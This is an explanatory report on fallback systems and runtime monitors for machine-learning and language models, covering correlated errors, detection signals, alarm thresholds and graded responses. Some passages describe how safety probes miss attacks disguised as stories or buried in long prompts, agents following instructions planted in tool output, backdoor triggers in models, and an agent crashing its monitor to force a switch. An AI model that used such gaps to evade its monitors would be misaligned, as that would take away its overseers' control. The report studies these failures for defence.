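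A backup model can degrade less than the opaque model and still predict poorly. On Miami house prices, LightGBM's score fell by 1.219 and the readable model's by 0.755, which leaves the readable model with at most 0.245 out of a possible 1. The researchers had also excluded 13 of their original 40 datasets because neither model beat guessing the average in the missing region. Switching models in such a case would do little for a lender whose alarm had gone off.

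Reading the model might not reveal the problem either. Some of its curves had pronounced bends where there were no training data, such as the curve for one additive's effect on the strength of concrete. Someone looking only at the curve could easily assume the bends were learned from data. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the number of training examples behind each part of the curve, which makes the gaps visible.

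A backup could instead avoid extrapolating. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that a score for how unusual an input is does not determine what to predict instead, so its method requires the operator to choose a fallback prediction in advance. The method then moves gradually from the model's answer towards that prediction as inputs become more unusual. A lender might choose the average default rate. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 2% and the average is 8%, an equal mix gives 5%. The average may also be wrong, especially in a slump, but the lender's assumption is easy to see.

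### Failing together

Ariane 5's backup for the unit that failed was an identical unit running the same software. It had failed on the same calculation 72 milliseconds earlier, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. In Amazon's terms, this was failover rather than fallback. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern in digital reactor controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

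Knight and Leveson tested how much it helps to use different designs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, which Knight and Leveson compare to about twenty years of operation. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests.

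Version 20 failed 936 of the million tests and version 8 failed only 323, but version 20 also failed all 323 of those. As a backup for version 20, version 8 would have had an error rate of 0.03% on all tests but 35% on the tests version 20 failed. With a perfect monitor, the pair would still have failed about two thirds less often than version 20 alone. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of failures for the pair would have been less than one.

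The students made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so different training did not prevent them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large. If two points are 10 units apart and the third lies 1 unit from the middle of the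 line between them, a circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through them has a radius of 13.

Changing the language or the agent did not remove these shared mistakes. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by removing mistakes that only one program made. The worst trio failed on 419 tests, the same number on which programs failed together within each language.

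### Independence between language models

Language models can share much more than a specification. Their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and a company's backup may be an earlier model from the same series. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

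Models also tended to make the same mistakes in other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

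For a fallback, it is more useful to measure how often the backup is wrong when the primary is wrong than how often both give the same wrong answer, because a backup that makes a different mistake is still wrong. Shared wrong answers are a bigger problem for a monitor that compares the two models, because it will miss them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for shared errors from which one can calculate the first measure. If both models have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the backup is wrong in a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the cases where the primary is wrong.

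Gorbett and colleagues estimated the correlation for 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation on false claims was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these figures to two models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

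| Correlation of errors | Backup also wrong when the primary is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 33% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 42% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100% |

A backup from another family looks better in the table because the table holds error rates equal. In the actual measurements, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased the rate. Differences in the models' individual accuracy outweighed most of the benefit of lower correlation.

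Adding more backups also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds open-ended mathematics and coding problems that none of them solved. Such problems were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

Choosing a different type of model may not help either if it is trained on the same data. In the heart study, the readable model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the opaque tree-based models. Spotorno and colleagues note that separate models can also share sensors, hardware and software tools. Grosvenor and colleagues check proposed actions against fixed rules and physical simulations instead of using a second language model as the judge. An orbit simulation is based on the laws of motion, so it is unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes. Few of the tasks that people give to language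 models can be checked against a reference like this.

An operator can directly measure how often the two models make the same mistakes. Across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is more informative than knowing who developed each model. The test needs to include the kinds of cases that would set off the alarm. Strong overall results are not enough, since version 8 also looked excellent on the full million tests.

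## How a monitor detects that the primary system can no longer be trusted

A backup helps only if something hands control to it in time. Few real systems have the perfect test that Sha's calculation assumed, so most monitors look for signs of trouble. Early signs leave more time to switch but are less closely tied to actual errors. Measured results are the most direct evidence, but they may arrive after the harm is done.

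| Signal | What the monitor computes | Earliest warning | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Whether speed, position and other conditions are within set ranges | Before the primary runs | Errors in normal conditions |
| Unusual input | How far the input is from the training data | Before the primary runs | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Text classifier | Whether a request or reply looks dangerous | Before the primary runs, for requests | Disguised requests |
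| Internal activity | A score based on the numbers inside the model | While the primary runs | Cases unlike those used to build the score |
| Uncertainty or disagreement | How much several answers differ | After the answers | Confident or shared errors |
| Measured results | The error rate, once the truth is known | Days to years later | Errors too recent to have results |

The Simplex decision module belongs in the first row. For a neural network that interprets camera images, engineers have no equations like those behind Simplex, so they must combine weaker signals.

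### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of monitor on one task, in which a neural network finds the runway in an image taken during landing so that other software can work out the aircraft's position.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its engineers intended. Here it checks that the aircraft's tilt is within set limits and that the aircraft is inside an approach cone, which extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side. The intended conditions also include clear daylight, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor cannot check for fog.

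An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the image with the training images. This monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. It flags the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that this particular network is failing. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in one of the network's last layers whenever it correctly detected a runway in training. They grouped these values and put a box around each group. The monitor flags a detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

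The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

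| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors missed | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 10.5 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. This total is close to the sum of what each caught separately, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three families complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2 percentage points of error instead of 9.7. The answers that got through were only slightly more reliable than the network's answers without any monitor. The OMS monitor was the most selective, since about 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22%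 for each of the other two.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good answers are not ready for safety-critical use. Better results are probably possible, because the team chose simple monitors to illustrate the three families and judged each image separately. A real aircraft could compare many images during one approach.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An ordinary input can still cause an error. On 12.7% of the test images, the model was wrong and neither the ODD monitor nor the OOD monitor flagged the image. In these cases the aircraft was inside the cone and the image looked normal on all four measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another example. Training settings that produce the best overall score can leave a model unable to recognise one particular traffic sign, so it will misread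 that sign even on an ordinary road.

An input can also be unusual without causing an error. In a second test, Dario and colleagues added glare, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the images. In the heaviest fog the OOD monitor flagged about 95% of the images, but the network was right on about 71%.

The monitor may also measure the wrong properties. A medium "frosted" blur raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, yet the OOD monitor caught only 6.0 points of that error. It flagged 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without the blur, apparently because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measures. The OMS monitor did not make up for such misses. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OMS monitor caught only 4.7 points of that error. It checks the values behind each runway the network detects, so it presumably has nothing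 to check when the network finds no runway.

More elaborate OOD detectors use the model's own features or confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that these detectors measure whether an input produces atypical features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from a different source than the training data. An operator deciding when to fall back cares more about whether the primary is making errors than about where its inputs come from, but *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting a model's failures. The operator should therefore test a monitor on the primary's actual mistakes.

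### Confidence and disagreement

Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and the monitor can flag low scores. A more elaborate method for language models is semantic entropy. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers with the same meaning score 0, a three-to-two split scores 0.67, and five different answers score 1.61. The check can finish before the user receives anything, but the model must first generate all five answers.

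Semantic entropy can give a reassuring score to a model that is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, while classifiers that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for semantic entropy because models repeat popular misconceptions with confidence, but the problem also occurs on other datasets. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

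Asking a different model, instead of asking the same one again, can expose mistakes that only one of them makes, but not the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found to be common.

### Waiting for results

Instead of relying on these indirect signs, a monitor could compare predictions with actual outcomes, but it would have to wait for them. In fraud detection, the outcome typically becomes known 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

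*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how delayed results affected the monitoring of a simulated mental-health classifier. The monitor raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, fell by more than 5% from its starting level. The alarm came soon after the decline began when results were immediate, and several steps later when they were delayed by a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the simulation ended before the monitor raised an alarm.

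Operators therefore often monitor the inputs while they wait for results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the right answer. Monitoring inputs can reveal only data drift. In an economic slump, a lender's applicants may report the same incomes and payment histories as last year while more of them default. The lender's stability index would hardly change. In the mental-health simulation, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and the monitors that worked without results gave no reliable signal.

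Some tools estimate a model's current accuracy from its confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the loans it gives a 10% risk of default do default. But concept drift damages calibration as well as accuracy, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the estimates then typically overstate performance.

### Reading the text and the model's internals

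When the danger is in the user's request, the monitor can be a second language model that reads the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor for requests for help with cyberattacks. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests and 14% of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, and 21% after another model rewrote them as part of a story. A classifier can also read the primary's reply, which may reveal more, but only after the primary has written some of it.

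Running a second model of similar size on every request can double the computing required. A probe needs much less. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results for each token and averages the totals over all the tokens. Because the language model computes the numbers anyway, the best probes in the Google study needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that a language-model classifier did. Probes can also act early. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that lets a probe stop a reply before the next token, or at least one token later on a server that handles many requests together.

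A probe can fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A version that scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score missed 3% of the long attacks, but it still missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. They also used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination did slightly better than Flash alone, though within the margin of uncertainty, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

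Probes on agents have a weaker record. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used probes to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output that it had just read. One probe had a high AUROC (0.92), but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. AUROC can be high despite this because it covers every threshold, including those with far more false alarms than an operator could accept. On two simpler tasks, monitors that combined probes with the visible text caught 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of refusals at the same false-alarm target.

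### What predictions alone cannot reveal

Internal readings can reveal a flaw that testing a model's answers misses. Suppose one lending model gives an application x the score s(x), and a second gives it s(x) + W·v(x), where v is 1 if the application contains a certain rare phrase and 0 if it does not. If the phrase never occurs in the test data, the two models give identical answers, so their accuracy, calibration, confidence and any other statistic based on the test inputs, the answers and the true outcomes are identical too. A check that uses only these will raise an alarm equally often for both models. Once the models are in use, anyone who knows the phrase can shift the second model's score by W by including it in an application.

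*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this as a general theorem. In its numerical example, two models that were indistinguishable in testing had accuracies of 82% and 41% in use.

The theorem assumes that the hidden feature is absent from the test data. This is realistic for a backdoor, a secret trigger that an attacker plants during training, because the attacker can pick a phrase nobody would think to test. The researchers also show that a very rare feature is almost as hard to detect as an absent one. They planted a trigger in a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. As they added it to more of the training messages, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 89%. The standard check on clean data, which measures how often the model's set of plausible answers includes the right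 one, fell only from 90% to 89%.

The theorem also assumes that all the evidence dates from before deployment. This holds when a regulator or a bank approves a model, but not for a monitor that runs during deployment, because that monitor receives the input containing the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues place such monitors outside the theorem, so it limits approval tests more than fallback. Detecting the trigger during deployment may still be hard, because one odd phrase barely changes how unusual a long document looks, and the model can assign high confidence to the manipulated answer.

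The proof shows that access to the model's workings is necessary before deployment, but not that it is enough. In the Telegram test, a measure of how far the model's reliance on different features had shifted rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger. That is below the 0.20 limit the researchers use elsewhere, so it would not have set off an alarm. When they planted a trigger in a small language model, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Examining the model's explanations on clean inputs did not reveal the attack, so an inspector would have had to look while the trigger was present.

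They had more encouraging results with a monitor that runs during use. It combines input drift, shifts in the model's explanations, and uncertainty, and it works without access to true outcomes. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of cases that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%.

### When the monitor itself fails

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists ways that monitors themselves fail, including incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and alert overload. The landing monitor's lack of weather data is an example of incomplete coverage. Stale information can cause a failure even when the monitor's rule is correct. The braking car described earlier needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its distance reading is half a second old, the monitor will record 55 m when the obstacle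 is only 45 m away, and the backup will take over too late.

Monitoring small samples can cause too many false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran the population stability index for 30 simulated days on data that had not changed. With 50 people a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days; with 100 people, on 29 days; and with 200, on an average of 1.6 days. The index sorts people into ten bins, so a sample of 50 puts about five people in each, and chance alone can change the proportions substantially. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 40%. Engineers who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

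A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. To tell the two apart, the operator can have the monitor send a regular all-clear and decide in advance what the system should do if one is late or missing. The monitor "fails open" if the primary carries on, and "fails closed" if the system stops or switches to the backup. Khatri's software offers both options, and Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks, where an unchecked reply is worse than a cut-off one. Black-Box Simplex fails closed, since it discards any plan it cannot check in time.

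When the monitor stops responding, the system should switch to the backup if running the primary unmonitored is riskier than running the backup until the monitor returns. That will often be true for a chatbot's safety check, but it is less clear for an aircraft whose backup can fly only in good weather. Failing closed in this way also creates a security risk, because anyone who can crash or overload the monitor, perhaps including the agent it watches, can force the switch to a weaker system. The robot survey recommends checking that the monitor is available before a task starts, and keeping some protection on the machine itself in case it loses contact with a remote monitor.

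A regular all-clear shows only that the monitor is running. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent operating a web browser, there were 23 independent safe cases for setting the alarm threshold, but reliably limiting false alarms to 5% required at least 59. The procedure therefore set no finite threshold, so the monitor could not raise an alarm whatever the agent did, and its false-alarm rate was zero. An operator can discover this failure by occasionally giving the monitor a case that should trigger an alarm.

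## Setting the threshold for switching, and for switching back

A monitor's score shows how suspicious the primary looks, and someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies a switch. For a single decision, this means comparing two expected losses. Let p be the chance that the primary will fail given the alarm, and L the loss if it does. Keeping the primary then costs p × L on average. Let q be the chance that the backup will fail given the same alarm, M the loss if it does, and c the performance that the operator gives up by using the backup at all. Switching costs c + q × M, so the operator should switch when

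p × L > c + q × M

Because failures are rare, p, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure, can be low even with a good monitor. Suppose the primary fails in 1 case per 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. Out of 100,000 cases, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms, so p is 95 out of 1,094, or about 8.7%.

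Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the stakes and the backup. The table uses c = 5 and treats a failure as equally bad whichever system causes it.

| Loss from a failure | Backup's failure rate after an alarm | Cost of keeping the primary | Cost of switching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 87 | 6 | Switch |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.3 | 5.1 | Keep |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 87 | 42 | Switch |
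| 1,000 | 10% | 87 | 105 | Keep |

Even though more than nine in ten alarms are false, switching in response to one is worthwhile if a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, but not if the loss would be 50.

The backup fails more often if the conditions that set off the alarm also weaken the backup. The 3.7% failure rate assumes that the backup fails in 42% of the cases where the primary does, as calculated earlier for two language models from the same family, and in 0.1% of the rest. Switching then saves 45 instead of 81. A backup can also do badly on false alarms, such as those from heavy fog in the runway tests described earlier. If the backup fails in more than about 8% of the cases that set off the alarm, the operator should keep the primary or stop.

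The 8.7% is an average over strong and weak alarms. An alarm that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be genuine, so the threshold should be the score at which p × L equals c + q × M. With a loss of 1,000 and a reliable backup, p is 0.6% at that score. With a loss of 50, p is about 10%.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar trade-off into the switch for a simulated six-rotor drone. The backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. The penalty is 1 for leaving the permitted airspace and a smaller amount, chosen by the designer, for opening the parachute. At each moment, the switch either opens the parachute or waits. The researchers trained it by trial and error to minimise the total penalty, in winds that would otherwise have pushed the drone out of its airspace on about a quarter of flights.

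The trained switch did consistently better than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. It used the drone's velocity and the wind as well as the distance, so it could treat a drone heading out of the airspace differently from one heading back in. The switch is just a weighted sum of these quantities, so it is easier to verify than a neural network. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) call existing switching rules overly conservative. They found that a learned rule could keep an experimental aircraft controller in use for longer without giving up the safety guarantee.

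### Evidence that builds up over time

An operator rarely has to decide on one reading. Several mildly suspicious readings in a row can be stronger evidence than one alarming one, and the standard way to add them up is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For each reading x, the monitor compares f₁(x), the probability of that reading if the primary has gone wrong, with f₀(x), its probability if the primary is healthy. It adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total S, which it never lets fall below zero:

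S = max(0, previous S + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Suppose a routine check on the primary model's work fails 10% of the time when the model is healthy and 30% of the time once it has gone wrong. A failed check then adds log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, to the running score, and a passed check subtracts 0.25.

| Check | Result | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0 |
| 2 | Fail | 1.10 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.85 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.60 |
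| 5 | Fail | 1.69 |
| 6 | Fail | 2.79 |

While the primary is healthy, each check lowers the total by 0.12 on average, so the total stays near zero. After the fault, each check raises it by 0.15 on average. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes this change in drift as the idea behind Page's method.

The monitor raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold. If the threshold is log γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ checks, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). In the example, a threshold of 6.9 gives an average of at least 1,000 checks. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no other method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case detection delay. His proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the operator knows both sets of probabilities. An operator usually has plenty of data on the healthy primary but has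 to guess what readings a failing one would produce.

A system under CUSUM will have a false alarm if it runs for long enough, but a test martingale limits the chance of ever having one. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each check that the primary has gone wrong, at odds that are fair if it has not. In the example, a failed check multiplies the gambler's money by 3 and a passed check multiplies it by 7/9. A healthy primary fails 10% of checks, so the average multiple is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, and the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose. The chance of the money ever reaching C dollars is then at most 1/C, by Ville's inequality (1939). If the alarm goes off at $100, as in an example from *Betting on Moments* (2026), the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

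CUSUM adds the logarithms of the gambler's multiples, so the two methods use the same numbers, but CUSUM in effect tops the gambler up to $1 whenever the money falls below that. Without the top-ups, the gambler may be almost broke when a fault occurs. After 1,000 healthy checks in the example, the gambler would typically need nearly 800 more checks to reach $100, while CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 would need about 45. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that for one martingale of this kind the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the fault. A partial remedy is to divide the first dollar among bets that start at different times, so that some of the money has not been lost when the fault occurs. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a restarting version that is more sensitive to late changes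 and keeps the limit on false alarms.

Researchers have adapted the betting method to several kinds of evidence. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) bets against the claim that a model's average loss is below a set limit, which suits an operator who cares about errors rather than unusual inputs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) applies the method to a relative of the Lyapunov function for systems with random disturbances. The function's value should not rise on average, and the bets win if it keeps rising.

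Other versions need no formula for healthy readings, because they rank each new reading against earlier ones and bet that the ranks will be abnormal. They require that the order of healthy readings carry no information, a condition called exchangeability. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how this condition fails when a model keeps learning during use and also produces the scores that the monitor bets on. The proof of the 1% limit no longer applies in that case.

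### Leaving time for the handover

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. For a moving machine, detection and handover must both finish before the machine leaves the recovery region. The table applies the CUSUM example to a car that travels at 20 m/s and runs ten checks a second.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay | Distance travelled during the delay |
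|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 60 m |
| 6.9 | 100 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 90 m |
| 13.8 | 28 hours | 9 seconds | 180 m |

Raising the threshold from 6.9 to 13.8 makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer and only doubles the delay. That trade-off suits a lender, but perhaps not the car. The car needs 50 m to stop once the backup takes over, so with the highest threshold the fault would have to begin at least 230 m from the obstacle for the car to stop in time. A better signal would help much more than a lower threshold. If the check failed 1% of the time when the primary was healthy and 90% of the time when it was not, the highest threshold would take about four checks to reach, and the car would travel 8 m before the backup took over.

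*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a monitor with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The planner accepts a step only if it is also the first step of a safe fallback plan that does not rely on the camera. In one simulation, a drone that had to cross a busy road slowed down until it found a plan to get all the way across, so it could always land on one side or the other. With a planner that looked for a fallback plan only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed on the road.

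Researchers used data to set the alarm threshold for a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera and brakes to a stop if its monitor raises an alarm. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and the test runs added rain, snow and darkness. The researchers recorded the anomaly score when the network's error first became too large in each of 100 calibration runs, then chose a threshold that nearly all of these scores exceeded. With the permitted miss rate set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in 900 test runs, and over 80% of the stops prevented a failure.

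A CUSUM threshold limits false alarms, and the number of misses then depends on the quality of the signal. This method limits misses instead, so it suits an operator for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm, though a poor signal can cause many false alarms. The operator also needs at least ten recorded faults to guarantee a miss rate below 10%, and at least a thousand to guarantee one below 0.1%. The guarantee weakens if conditions in use differ from those in the calibration runs.

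Choosing where to land a drone may take deliberation, unlike braking to a stop. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a fast detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier flights. If the scene is unusual, a large language model decides whether it is dangerous and which landing area to use. While the model decides, the planner follows a path from which every option is still reachable, which in practice slows the drone. The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated scenarios.

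| Planner | Drone reached the chosen landing area |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the alarm | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback plan ready but assumes no delay in choosing it | 23% |
| Keeps several plans ready and allows for the delay | 100% |

The planner with 23% is the earlier Fallback-Safe design, so planning for the delay accounts for most of the difference. The 100% measures only whether the drone reached the area the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written scenarios, the best model, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

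The simulation also assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. On the team's drone hardware, step-by-step answers from GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, and those from a smaller model took 3.1 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the guarantee holds only if the operator plans for the slowest answer.

Another solution is to do the slow thinking before anything goes wrong. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), during normal flight, AI models identified flat roofs where a drone could land and listed likely dangers, such as high temperature. This preparation took at least 13 seconds. After an alarm, the drone only had to check places against the list (about 0.01 seconds) and plan a route (1.3 seconds).

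Preparation reduces accuracy only slightly if the software that compares descriptions is good. In tests with a walking robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe but a person on a ladder was not, the best version of the prepared method recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. A reasoning model that judged each description as it came up recognised 95% of the unsafe descriptions and 80% of the safe ones. Two other versions of the prepared method recognised only 51% and 59% of the unsafe descriptions. The method also handles only fixed fallback locations, so it could not yet prepare a car to merge into a moving lane.

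### Graded responses

A single cut-off allows only full trust or none. With several responses, the operator can take a cheap precaution early and save the expensive one for stronger evidence. The table extends the earlier example, in which a failure costs 1,000. It uses invented figures for how much each response costs and how much of the primary's expected loss remains.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss that remains | Cheapest when p is |
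|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100% | Below 0.1% |
| Warn a person | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1% to 0.45% |
| Restrict the primary's actions | 2 | 40% | 0.45% to 1% |
| Switch to the backup | 6, including the backup's own failures | 0% | Above 1% |

At p = 0.6%, which would be the single cut-off, keeping the primary and switching to the backup each carry a loss of 6, while restricting the primary carries a loss of 4.4. Stopping altogether carries a loss of 40 and is never the best choice here, because the backup is reliable. It has the lowest loss if the backup fails in more than 3.5% of cases and p is above 9.5%.

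Dai and colleagues apply their graded scheme to an AI system that orders stock for a supply chain. The monitor checks, among other things, whether orders to the factory vary more than customer demand. If they do, the system falls back to a base-stock policy, which orders enough to return stock to a fixed level. Dai and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by weighing misses, false alarms and delay against the workload for human reviewers, and recording the reason for each escalation. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Bank regulators have used a graded scheme for decades, in the traffic-light tests covered in the next section.

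Some experimental evidence comes from robots. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, gave a robot arm three responses to an unusual camera image. The arm first pauses for four or five seconds. If the image still looks wrong, it moves about 2 cm, and if that doesn't help, it returns to a starting position like those from which it has succeeded before. The researchers disturbed the arm, for example by putting a hand in front of its target.

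| | Reaching a door handle | Putting an object in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Success without recovery | 0 of 20 | 12 of 25 |
| Success with recovery | 15 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
| Pauses that led to success | 3 of 48 | 3 of 37 |
| Small moves that led to success | 3 of 45 | 2 of 31 |
| Restarts that led to success | 9 of 42 | 7 of 29 |

The improvement on the door handle is too large to be luck, but the difference of three successes on the bowl could easily be luck. The arm succeeded in only 14 of 25 attempts at the bowl even when nobody disturbed it, so recovery could not have helped much more. In both tasks, the drastic response, restarting, worked most often. But the restarts came last, when some of the disturbances may have been over, so this does not show that the arm should have restarted at once.

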